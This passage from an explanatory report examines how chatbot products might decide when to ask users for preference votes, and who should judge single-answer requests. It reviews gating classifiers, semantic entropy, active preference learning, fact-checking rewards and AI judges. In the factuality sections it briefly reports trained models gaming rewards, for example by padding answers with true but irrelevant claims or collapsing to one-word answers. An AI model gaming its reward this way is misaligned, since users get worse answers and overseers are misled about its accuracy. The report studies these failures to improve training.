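Reducing the burden on users can also have drawbacks. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models a chatbot that can ask users what they want before it writes anything. Although such questions differ from votes on finished answers, because the chatbot uses the reply immediately for the person who gave it, the model shows who loses when a system avoids asking.

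Each user has n preferences, all of them yes-or-no. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each user departs from their group's taste on any one preference with probability p. The chatbot knows how common each group is, but not which group a given user belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. The user's benefit is

utility = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs a user as much as one wrong guess.

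Suppose a toast involves ten such preferences, like whether to include jokes or childhood stories, and p is 10%. If the two groups are equally common, guessing every preference gives an average utility of 5. Asking one question identifies most users' group and raises the average to about 7.4. But if 90% of users belong to the same group, asking nothing and writing every toast to the majority's taste gives the highest average utility. The table, calculated from the formula, shows the results for each group.

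| Questions asked | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Two | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Two questions would help the minority a lot, but everyone has to answer them, and most people would have got a suitable toast anyway. A company that maximises average satisfaction will therefore ask nothing, and a tenth of its users will get toasts that are wrong in almost every way.

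Park and colleagues then gave more weight to the users who fare worst, which can justify more questions. But unless the chatbot asks about everything, all its remaining guesses could still be wrong for some user. In the theoretical model, giving the worst-off users extreme weight therefore brings the best number of questions back down to zero.

Another test of the idea used a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The task was to work out which two kinds each person liked best, and the penalty for each question was 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. Asking one or two questions was no better than asking none, and asking four gave the highest average utility. With a strong preference for equality, the best number rose to nine, and with an even stronger one, it was best to ask about all ten.

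To keep things simple, the model assumes that the chatbot has exact figures for how common each taste is and, as in the sushi test, that a question is an equal nuisance to everyone. In reality, a question is a bigger nuisance to someone who is in a hurry or who reads slowly in the language of the chat.

For votes, the warning applies mostly to open-ended requests. If a company stops asking about toasts once it can predict what most people will choose, it will learn very little about everyone else. It loses less by not asking about the date when term ends, because the correct date doesn't depend on the user's taste. But a gate might treat a common preference as the single right answer. Park and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a flag next to the Eiffel Tower, which an AI system would probably take to mean the French flag. Most users would agree, so a gate trained on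 their behaviour could easily skip asking for a vote.

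## How can a system decide whether to ask?

A system can decide whether to ask based on what the user typed, how much several answers to the request agree, or how well the company can already predict which answer the user will prefer. Checking the request takes the least computation, because the system can do it before writing a second answer. Comparing answers takes more, but it can reveal problems that the wording of the request doesn't. Predicting the user's preference requires a model of what people prefer. Each method fails on some requests that another handles well, so a product would probably need to combine them.

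### Classifying the request

The simplest gate gives a small language model the request and a list of request types, and asks it to label the request. This takes one short call, which should take far less computation than writing a second answer. The model also needs the earlier conversation, since a message like "10 more" means nothing alone. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages this way for OpenAI, including up to ten earlier messages each time. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, describes a two-pass classifier that chooses a broad type, such as programming help, and then a narrower one within it.

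The choice of types matters more than the number of passes. A footnote in OpenAI's study separates requests whose answer should be the same for all users, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, from those whose answer should depend on the user, such as a training plan. This distinction is more useful for a gate than sorting messages by whether the user is asking for something, wants a task done or is expressing a feeling or view, as the study does, because "asking" covers both who was president after Lincoln and what to look for in a health plan.

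*WildSEEK* (2026) makes a similar distinction and lists phrases that help to detect it. "Who is" and "when did" suggest a factual question, while "how to", "should I", "compare" and "best" suggest one that needs reasoning or judgement. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) adds unclear questions. Some are visibly incomplete, like "When do schools finish?" Others look complete but have several meanings that only someone with the right background knowledge would notice. In both cases, the system should ask what the user means.

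Combining these distinctions gives a set of types that a gate could use:

| Type of request | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | When did the Titanic sink? | Shows one answer |
| Checkable task | What is 17% of 240? | Runs a check and shows one answer |
| Unclear | When do schools finish? | Asks what the user means |
| Explanation | Explain the moon's phases to a ten-year-old | Checks the facts, then may ask for a vote on presentation |
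| Advice | Which of these two jobs should I take? | May ask for a vote |
| Writing | Write a toast for my sister's wedding | May ask for a vote |
| Sensitive | How should I plan for my father's dementia care? | Shows one answer |

There is some evidence that a classifier can find open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 86 people check 100 requests from a dataset of open-ended ones, with three people judging each request. For 89 requests, at least two of the three agreed that there could reasonably be several different answers. For each of the other 11, one person did, so none was a clear mistake. But the test included only requests from the open-ended dataset, so it doesn't measure how many suitable requests a gate would wrongly exclude.

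People also disagree about how to classify requests, which limits how accurate any classifier can be. A newsletter article about OpenAI's study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that the company validated its classifiers on only 149 conversations. The human judges agreed moderately on topics, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A gate that only has to separate two broad types of request might do better, because they are easier to tell apart than OpenAI's 24 topics.

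### How much traffic would the gate exclude?

Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for information grew from 14% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Practical guidance stayed at about 29%, writing fell from 36% to 24%, and technical help fell from 12% to around 5%. None of these categories exactly matches requests with one right answer. Requests for information include recipes and products to buy, which are partly matters of taste, but calculations (3% of messages) and some of the requests for tutoring (10%) do have one right answer. It seems reasonable to guess that between a fifth and a third of messages do.

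More recent figures show that the types often mix. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied a classifier to three public collections of chats and allowed more than one label for each entry. It labelled 34% of WildChat, 42% of LMSYS and 58% of ShareGPT as information retrieval. In each collection, the shares for all labels add up to between 212% and 326%, so an average entry has two or three labels. A gate that forced each request into a single type would therefore lose a lot of detail.

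These collections are less reliable for estimating the shares themselves, because their users are unusual. *How people use ChatGPT* found that programming's share in WildChat is four to seven times as large as in a broader sample.

ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If a gate excluded a third of them, more than 1.7 billion would remain, far more than a company could want votes on. The company can therefore reject doubtful requests and still get enough votes. When the goal is to collect training data, including a bad comparison probably does more harm than missing a good one.

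### Hard cases for a classifier

"What is the best first programming language?" starts like a factual question but asks for a judgement. Under WildSEEK's guidelines, it would count as analytical because of the word "best". That seems right, since the answer depends on whether the person wants to make games, build websites or analyse data. But a chatbot might well recommend Python every time, and a vote between two such answers could only be about how they explain the recommendation. The system would learn more by asking what the person wants to do, and the person would get a better answer.

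The word "best" can also mislead, because a question that contains it may have only one answer. "What is the best move in this chess position?" often does, and a chess program can find it. Requests for writing aren't always open-ended either. About two thirds of the writing messages in OpenAI's study asked ChatGPT to work on text the user had supplied, such as by editing, translating or summarising it. Some of these tasks, like correcting the spelling in an email, have very nearly one right result, though others, like making the email friendlier, have many.

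Wording alone can't resolve all these cases. It also can't show whether the model can answer a factual question correctly, or whether its two answers would differ. The system has to generate some answers to find out.

### Comparing several answers

*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers to one request differ in meaning. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question about a particular school's summer term. The system puts answers that mean the same thing into one group, usually by having a language model judge whether each implies the other. "Term ends on 18 June" and "The last day is June 18" go together, while "Term ends on 25 June" starts a new group. In its simplest form, the calculation is

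semantic entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group. If all eight agree, the entropy is 0. If six give one date and two give another, it is about 0.81 bits, and an even split between two dates gives 1 bit. When the entropy is 0, two answers to the question would say the same thing, so the gate doesn't ask for a vote.

High entropy is harder to interpret. Eight wedding toasts would probably form eight groups, which gives 3 bits, the maximum for eight answers. This is a good sign, because the user has alternatives to choose from. But if eight answers about when term ends scored 3 bits, at least seven of them would be wrong. The system therefore needs to know the type of request before it can use the entropy.

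So when two answers disagree about a fact, the system should check it. A user's preference can make one toast better than another for their purpose, but it can't change when term ends. The system can search the school's website, run a calculation or pass the question to a qualified judge. If the answers differ because the question was unclear, it can ask the user what they meant. Disagreements about facts are still valuable to the company because they show where the model is unreliable.

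In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) built a training method around this kind of check. For each maths or physics problem, a model writes eight solutions, and the system counts how many reach the same final answer. It treats the most common answer as the winner of a comparison and the least common as the loser. When the model is consistent enough, the system trains it mostly on these labels. It sends the least consistent cases to a more reliable judge, up to 300 per round.

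Consistency was a good guide to correctness. On three sets of problems, its correlation with accuracy was between 0.78 and 0.91 after one round of training, and above 0.95 after four. The best cutoff was agreement among about four or five of the eight solutions. For Llama3-8B, a fairly small model, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 23.5% to 43.6%, while the best rival method reached 39.4%. The choice of problems to check mattered much less for Qwen3-4B, which started at 88.4%. After four rounds, all the methods scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other.

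Agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, though. A model can give the same wrong date eight times, for example because it learned last year's calendar. To find such errors, Xu and colleagues sent the judge some consistent answers to problems unlike those the model was known to solve correctly. Depending on the dataset, 83% to 87% of the answers they selected this way were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when they chose the least consistent of the consistent answers. These figures come from Llama3-8B after training, when it still failed most of the problems, so a current chatbot would presumably make far fewer consistent errors.

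The judge in these experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, so COACT's results do not show whether chat users could have done the checking. The results do suggest that a system can identify, without asking users, many of the factual questions that need checking.

### How many answers does this take?

To decide whether a vote would be pointless, two answers may be enough. If the two that the user would see mean the same thing, the product can show one and discard the other. Finding errors takes more. Suppose a model gives the right date 80% of the time and the same wrong date otherwise. Two answers will disagree 32% of the time, while a set of eight will contain a disagreement about 83% of the time. (The 80% is invented.)

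Writing eight answers to every request would be wasteful, but writing them only for the 1% of requests that the system is considering for a comparison adds about 7% to the total number of answers. Writing an ordinary second answer to those requests would add 1%. The system could reduce the extra computation by having the model write only its final answer, such as the date. It could also generate the answers at the same time, so that the user wouldn't wait much longer.

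Grouping by meaning works worst for long answers. Two explanations of the moon's phases may contain the same facts, while only one is clear to a ten-year-old. If the system groups them together, it will miss a useful vote. A strict grouping rule can also separate two answers because one adds a harmless detail. For explanations, comparing the factual claims separately from the presentation makes more sense.

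### Asking only about unfamiliar differences

Even if a request is open-ended and the answers differ, the company may have collected enough votes on that kind of difference. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, propose a rule for when to stop. Their method, APPO, describes each answer by a list of features. These could be anything measurable, such as how funny or how formal a toast is. Subtracting one answer's features from the other's gives a list of differences, z. The system also keeps a matrix, Σ, that records which differences people have already judged. It asks for a vote when

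√(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) > Γ

The left side is the system's uncertainty about the comparison, and Γ is a threshold. When the uncertainty is at or below Γ, the system doesn't ask and leaves the model unchanged. After each vote, the system adds zzᵀ to the matrix, which reduces its uncertainty about similar pairs. (The paper's step-by-step listing leaves out the inverse, Σ⁻¹, but the explanation and proofs include it.)

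With a single feature, the matrix is a number, and the uncertainty is the size of the difference divided by the square root of that number. Suppose the feature is humour, the funny and solemn toasts differ by 0.9, the matrix starts at 1, and the threshold is 0.3. Each vote adds 0.9², or 0.81, to the matrix.

| Votes so far | Matrix value | Uncertainty | Ask for a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | Yes |
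| 1 | 1.81 | 0.669 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.24 | 0.437 | Yes |
| 9 | 8.29 | 0.313 | Yes |
| 10 | 9.10 | 0.298 | No |

The system asks ten times and then stops. If the two toasts are equivalent, the difference is 0, so the uncertainty is 0 from the start and the system never asks. The proposal needs this behaviour, and the formula produces it without a separate check for duplicates. With more features, votes about humour do little to reduce uncertainty about length, so the system would still ask users to choose between a long toast and a short one.

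Ji and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the total number of votes is at most of the order of

d² / Δ²

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest gap in score between the best answer to any request and an answer that isn't equally good. Doubling the number of features or halving the gap therefore makes the limit four times as large. But the limit doesn't grow with the number of requests, so a system that serves ten times as many users doesn't need ten times as many votes. The reason is that the system asks only when its uncertainty is above the threshold, and every such vote adds a substantial amount to the matrix. That can't go on forever.

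The limit covers the worst case and can be very loose. In the toast example, one of the paper's intermediate results caps the number of votes at about 390, while the system asks for ten.

The proof also makes strong assumptions. The features must be known in advance, the score must be a weighted sum of them, and the weights must be the same for everyone. If half of users like jokes and half don't, after ten votes the system may estimate that humour makes no difference on average and stop asking about it. Learning each user's taste would require a separate matrix per user, and ten questions per person about humour alone would be far too many. The system could start from what similar users prefer, but the theory doesn't cover that.

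Another weakness, which matters more for factual questions, is that the rule measures how unfamiliar a difference is but not whether the user can judge it. Two different dates have different features, so a system using the rule may well ask the user to choose between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, describes models that estimate how reliable each judge is, but many of them assume that a judge's expertise is the same in every context. That is clearly wrong for chat users, who judge toasts much better than dates.

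### A practical version with half the labels

A large language model has no short list of known features, so Ji and colleagues also built a practical version for DPO, called ADPO. It drops the matrix and looks only at how far apart the model scores the two answers. If the scores are far apart, the system trusts its own prediction and trains on that as if it were a vote. If they are close, it requests a real label. (One equation in the paper states this condition the wrong way round, but the explanation and the results fit this version.)

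The main experiment used a threshold of 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the system therefore requests a label whenever each answer's predicted chance of winning is between about 18% and 82%. The model being trained starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so every score gap is initially zero and the system requests a label for every pair. It requests fewer as training makes the model more confident.

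Ji and colleagues tested the method using a 7-billion-parameter model and about 62,000 labelled pairs. They measured the results on six automatic tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Training method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Only close pairs, with other pairs left out | 38,000 | 58.46 |
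| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels. However, ordinary DPO did almost as well when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the saving didn't require choosing which pairs to ask about. Asking about close pairs and leaving out the rest was no better than stopping early. Results improved when the system also trained on its own predictions for the other pairs.

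The higher average also depends on one test. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lower on three of the other five tests. Without TruthfulQA, its average would be about 0.3 points below full DPO's. Although the paper describes the labels as human, the dataset seems to be a version of UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4.

ADPO requests a label when two answers have similar scores, and equivalent answers get nearly the same score. A chat product using it would therefore keep asking users to choose between two statements of the same date, a serious flaw that APPO doesn't have. Like preference variance, ADPO also can't distinguish two equivalent toasts from two different ones that are equally popular, so it would need an earlier check to remove equivalent answers.

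### Do close pairs or clear ones teach more?

Recent papers disagree about whether developers should collect labels for pairs that are hard to call or pairs with a large difference in quality. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for close pairs. Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair correctly with as few labels as possible. For each pair, they estimate the gap between the two scores and a margin of error around it. The greedy version of their method then asks about the pair with the largest value of

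margin of error − size of the estimated gap

Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 1.5, give or take 1. The true gap is between 0.5 and 2.5, so the winner is clear. For another pair, the gap is 0.1, give or take 0.4, so either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun's method asks about the second pair, because a vote could still change the predicted winner, while a method that uses only the margin of error would ask about the first.

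This method can provably save many labels. In one constructed case, a standard method needs on the order of d/ε² labels and this one needs on the order of d + 1/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the gap for the one close pair. With 100 features and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the reported experiments, the method also needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets.

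But if the gap is 0.01, the second term of the formula alone comes to 10,000 labels, nearly all of them used on a pair that hardly matters. Zhao and Jun assume that exact ties never happen. Ties would be common in a chat product, and the method could keep requesting labels for them without ever finding a winner.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open models answer each request, then chose two of the answers using a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. Another language model judged the pair on the four qualities used in UltraFeedback. The researchers used the results to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

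| How the pair was chosen | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Likely best answer against likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Pairs with a large gap were much better for training the language model, which did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of them than with 60,000 random pairs. The advantage was smaller for the reward model, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise. Two other methods, which tend to pair strong answers with each other, did worse than random selection on both measures. The researchers suggest that a pair with a large gap gives a clearer lesson and a less noisy label. The advantage of these pairs also depends partly on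 DPO, since large enough sets of random pairs did remarkably well with two other training methods.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Zhao and Jun want to know which answer people prefer, and they learn little from a vote on an obvious winner. Melikidze and colleagues want a better language model, and a pair with an obvious winner gives the model a good example to imitate and a bad one to avoid. For the last row of the table, the researchers assumed that the much larger Qwen model's answer was better, without anyone judging the pairs. Training on those pairs still produced the best language model.

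As with preference variance, a large gap is a better reason to train on a pair than to show it to a user. A close pair may be worth showing, but only if the answers differ in a way that the user cares about and can judge.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build part of this condition into the model of how people vote. They place the user and the answers on a map, where the user prefers whichever answer is nearer. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances from the user to answers A and B, the chance of choosing A is

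1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = (D_B − D_A) / (σ √(D_A² + D_B²))

and σ sets how noisy people's choices are. Suppose that the map is a line, that the user is at 1, and that σ is 0.5. If the answers are at 0.1 and −0.1, the user picks the nearer one 63% of the time, because the two are almost the same. If they are at 1 and −1, the figure is 88%. If they are at 10 and −10, it falls back to 63%, because both are so far from what the user wants. The method therefore looks for pairs that are a moderate distance apart, like two toasts of similar length with different tones.

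It is plausible that people struggle to choose between very different answers, but Nadagouda and colleagues assumed this and didn't test it on people. They tried the method on synthetic data, on the stored choices of one person who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and on a simulated robot. On the summaries, the method mainly saved computing time. It selected pairs much faster than a search through all the available pairs, and it predicted the person's choices about as well.

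None of these methods can reliably tell whether a person has a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some votes reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and some reflect no preference. It adds that researchers don't yet have tools to tell which kind a given vote is. A system that looks for uncertain votes could easily select the ones that reflect no preference.

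The experiments also used stored datasets, simulated choices or labels from a language model instead of live chat users. ActiveUltraFeedback chooses which two answers to judge for every request, so it doesn't test when to leave a request out. Melikidze and colleagues list choosing requests and an interface for human judges as future work.

### Three requests through a combined gate

A combined gate would run the cheap checks first, and could work like this:

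1. Choose a small share of requests, such as 1%, as candidates. (Choosing them at random also makes it easier to correct for bias later.)
2. Classify each candidate. Drop sensitive requests, ask what the user means by unclear ones, and show a single answer to factual questions after any check they need.
3. For the rest, write two answers and compare their facts. Correct or replace an answer that contains an error.
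4. Show both answers if they still differ in a way the user can judge, and if the expected value of another vote is greater than the cost of asking.

The request "When do schools finish?" stops at the second step because it is unclear. The system asks whether the user means the school day or the school year, and which place they are asking about. A direct question can show what they meant without making them read two full answers, as a vote would. If the user names a school and says they mean the year, the request becomes a factual one, and the system writes eight short answers. If all eight give the same date, it shows one of them. If six give one date and two give another, it looks up the school's calendar instead of asking the user to vote.

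"Write a toast for my sister's wedding" passes the second step because it is open-ended. At the third, the system checks that both toasts have the right name and don't invent stories about the sister. One toast is funny and the other is solemn, so they clearly differ in a way the user can judge. The fourth step depends on what the company wants to learn. If it wants to know how much people like humour on average, the system would stop asking after ten votes under APPO's rule in the one-feature example. If it wants to adapt to this user and knows nothing about their taste, the vote would still provide about 0.28 bits of information under the earlier assumptions. Under ADPO's rule, the system would keep asking for as long as the two toasts were equally popular, however many votes the company had.

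The request to explain the moon's phases to a ten-year-old is mixed, so the third step matters most. Suppose one answer explains the phases by how much of the moon's sunlit half we see, and the other by the Earth's shadow. The second explanation is a common mistake, since the shadow causes lunar eclipses. An adult asking for help might not notice the mistake, and might vote for that answer because it is simpler. The system therefore replaces the mistaken answer before showing the user either one.

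The user then sees two correct explanations, one that suggests walking around a lamp with a ball and one that tells a story about the moon's month. The screen could ask "Which would work better for your ten-year-old?" instead of "Which response do you prefer?", because the user, unlike the company, knows the child. Training on the user's choice won't reward a factual error, since both explanations are correct.

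## Who should judge single-answer requests if users do not?

Whoever judges a single-answer request needs a way to find the correct answer, and the user who asked usually has none. A program can check a calculation or test code, and an AI model can compare a stated fact with reliable web pages. Where neither is possible, a company can rely on an AI model's own judgement, pay an expert, or wait for the user to report a mistake. Researchers have tried all of these, and the evidence is strongest for automatic checks. Some of the fact-checking methods did much worse when other people repeated the experiments.

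### Automatic checks for maths and code

A verifiable reward suits a request like "What is 17% of 240?", because a program can compare the model's answer with the known one, 40.8. For code, the program runs tests. Once someone has written the check, it needs no more human time, and a wrong answer gets no reward, however well written it is.

Two correct answers can still differ in quality, since one explanation may be clearer than the other. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, use preferences to separate such answers without letting them override correctness. The model writes several answers to a question, and the system ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. A reward model then settles the order within each group by scoring the steps of the reasoning. If there are G answers, the one ranked r gets a training signal of

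2 − 4(r − 1)/(G − 1)

Each answer gets a value based on its rank, from +2 for the top answer, which training makes more likely, to −2 for the bottom one. Suppose three of six answers are correct, but the reward model gives its highest score to a wrong one. That answer ranks fourth, behind the three correct ones, and gets −0.4. Using the reward model alone would have given it +2. But if all six answers are wrong, the one with the highest score still gets +2, so the method can reward a persuasive mistake on questions the model can't yet answer.

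In one test, a small model judged whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. It averaged 54.7% accuracy when trained with the reward model, 57.7% with the correctness check and 59.5% with both. Another method, which also checked individual reasoning steps automatically, reached 60.8%. Adding preferences to the correctness check therefore helped a little, though slightly less than the more detailed check did.

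A check on the final answer can miss errors in the reasoning. *FARCA* (2026) points out that a model can guess or invent facts in its reasoning and still earn the reward if the final answer is right. The check therefore works better for a user who wants only the number than for one who wants to learn how to calculate it.

### Checking facts against sources

For a question like "When did the Titanic sink?", the system can look for the answer in published sources. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built a reward this way in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They used GPT-4.1 to select real chat requests whose answers contained checkable facts, then saved up to ten web pages for each request and dropped any request with fewer than three. During training, another language model compared each new answer with the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if nothing in the answer contradicted the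 passages and 0 otherwise.

In long answers from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, the share of false claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The number of correct claims barely changed, so the model hadn't simply learned to write less. On short questions it admitted ignorance more often, and wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The researchers also tried DPO on pairs of answers with similar lengths but different accuracy, which only reduced the share of false claims in long answers to 66.9%.

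Under this reward, an answer with one wrong date scores the same as an answer with ten, and a claim that no saved page mentions does not lower the score. Saying "I don't know" also gets full marks. A penalty for moving too far from the original model is meant to stop the model from saying it all the time.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a more graduated reward, which combines accuracy, detail and relevance. It reports that false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points across six tests, while answers became over 20% more detailed. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, later tested what appears to be the same method, along with four others. The part of its reward that measures accuracy is

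S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. An answer that says only "Term ends on 18 June" scores 1/2 if the date is right. If the model adds nine true facts about the school, the score rises to 10/11, although the parent has learned nothing more about the date. An AI judge's score for relevance is supposed to discourage this, but Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies.

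The researchers did not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method, they found no significant improvement over the untrained model, except in two cases on long answers. Two methods lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, by about 18 and 25 points. The model trained with one of these two had learned to give one-word answers even when asked for long ones.

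The reproduction wasn't exact. For example, the run that tried to repeat the graduated reward's published results used only a tenth of the original training. The reproduction also left out the stricter reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which gives no bonus for extra claims and so may be harder to exploit. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an automatic fact-check is a reliable judge, because the choice of evidence and of AI judge changed the scores more than any training method did.

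### Pairs with a known right and wrong answer

A company that has checked two answers can also label the accurate one as the winner and train on the pair as usual, without asking anyone to vote. Part of the proposal has a precedent. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this only for requests that needed factual answers, which it identified by prompting a language model. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" counted as factual, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon did not.

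In a small pilot study on biographies, the effect of training depended on where the winning answers came from. When both answers in each pair came from the model itself, training raised the share of correct facts from 37.9% to 41.6%. In another version, the winning answers came from a model that could look things up, and the losing ones from the model without that help. Training then lowered the share from 35.7% to 23.5%, even though the winning answers were much more accurate than the losing ones. Lin and colleagues think this teaches a model to state details it hasn't learned.

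This is awkward for the question about when term ends. If the model never writes the right date itself, adding that date as the winning answer might teach it to sound sure about dates in general. The date will also change next year. It seems more sensible to use the school's website to correct the reply, and to train the model to look up dates like this one.

For the full method, the researchers had Llama-2 70B write several answers to each factual request. They paired the answer with the highest share of correct facts with the one with the lowest, and dropped pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the request. They combined these pairs with ordinary preference pairs for all requests. They also changed an earlier stage of training so that the model learned to answer factual requests from answers it had written itself, and other requests from answers written by people.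 Accuracy on biographies rose from 42.3% to 47.9%, and the model did about as well as before on general requests.

Sorting the requests mattered mostly for those that weren't factual. When the researchers used accuracy to build pairs for every request, the accuracy of biographies rose slightly, from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the model's win rate on general requests fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. That makes sense, since the number of correct facts is a poor way to choose between two stories. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME with substitutes for some unreleased parts, the gain in accuracy reappeared, but the win rate on general requests was only 37.7%. Separating factual requests may therefore protect other answers less well than the original results suggest.

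### AI judges with written criteria

Explanations are harder to check than dates, because an answer can be accurate and still leave out the main point. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses written criteria for each question that list the information a good answer should cover, drawing on a reference document where one is available. For a question about the moon's phases, the criteria might require the answer to explain that the phases depend on how much of the sunlit half we see, and not to attribute them to the Earth's shadow. An AI judge can then check for specific points, which is a more definite task than deciding which answer is better.

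Criteria can also describe what a particular user wanted. For *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 compared ordinary answers with answers tailored to preferences that users had expressed later in the chat. GPT-4 tended to choose the ordinary answers unless it was given a list of those preferences, in which case it usually chose the tailored answers. The test is partly circular, since the same preferences had guided the tailored answers, but it shows how much an AI judge's choice can depend on its instructions.

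AI judges also differ systematically from people, for example by favouring a particular style. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, separate a judge's bias from what people prefer. They treat the judge's preference, on the Bradley–Terry model's scale, as the difference between the two answers' human scores plus a bias.

Suppose a judge favours long answers. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, the company can't tell which quality the judge responded to. In the simplest case, with one measure of quality and one of bias, the information that the judge's choices provide about human preferences is

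A − C²/D

Here A is the information they would provide if the company already knew the bias, D is the information they provide about the bias, and C is how much the two overlap in the chosen pairs. If A and D are both 10 and C is 9, only 1.9 of A is left. If C is 0, nothing is lost. The method therefore chooses pairs in which quality and bias don't go together, such as a good short answer and a poor long one. It prioritizes differences that would most affect the trained model.

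Du and colleagues tested this with 17 AI judges on about 50,000 Arena comparisons. They measured regret, the gap between a model based on the labels and one based on a much larger set of human votes. Regret was 29.1% lower than with a similar method that ignored the overlap. But the practical benefit looks small so far, because accuracy in predicting people's votes was almost the same, at 58.27% compared with 58.21% for the similar method and 58.22% for choosing pairs at random.

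An AI judge can seem fair on a mixture of requests because its errors cancel out. For example, it might score long answers to factual questions too high and long toasts too low. If the gate sends it only the factual questions, the errors no longer cancel, so a company should test the judge on the kinds of request the gate will send it. For factual questions, the company should also test the judge against checked answers instead of votes, because a judge that matched people's votes perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

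### Dividing the work between people and AI

A company could also use both kinds of judge and decide which comparisons each should label. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a system for this, developed at the research institute Ai2. The researchers collected more than 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both crowd-workers and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the labels and scored them on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Then they fitted a regression to predict that score from features of the comparisons with human labels in the mixture, such as the length of the request and the similarity of the two answers. The system used the regression to estimate the scores of new mixtures without training a reward model on each, and picked the mixture with the highest estimate.

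A mix of AI labels and about 37% human labels beat human labels alone. Human labels helped most on requests with moderate safety concerns or a moderate number of goals and constraints. Miranda suggests that simple requests may not need a human judge, and that very complex ones may be at least as hard for people to judge as for AI.

The article doesn't quantify the improvement over GPT-4's labels alone or specify whether factual requests went to GPT-4. It therefore supports sharing the work, but not the specific division in the proposal. The crowd-workers also hadn't written the requests, so the result provides little evidence about how useful a bride's sibling would be as a judge of toasts.

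Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They had 416 paid raters and several AI models answer 3,957 questions with known answers, about subjects including facts, reasoning, deception by AI systems and unsafe instructions to robots. Each question went to a committee of three people, who answered separately, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. They were often right on different questions.

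| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router, which always picked a correct answer if either source had one, would score 78.0%. The real routers, most of which compared how confident the people and the model were, scored far lower. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help for the raters, they averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even though the scoring was generous, counting only the routing rule that did best on the test questions. With all the test questions pooled, the best router for Sonnet and unaided people gained about 1 point out of a possible 12.

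They also tried a router that read only the question, as a simple gate would. On average it scored about 1 point below the AI model it was paired with, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of its rules sent people factual questions that a web search could settle, which is the opposite of what the proposal recommends. But on questions from FACTS, a test that requires searching, committees were right 80% of the time, while Sonnet and Gemini, which could both search, scored 81% and 89%. So people have no clear advantage on such questions when the AI can search too.

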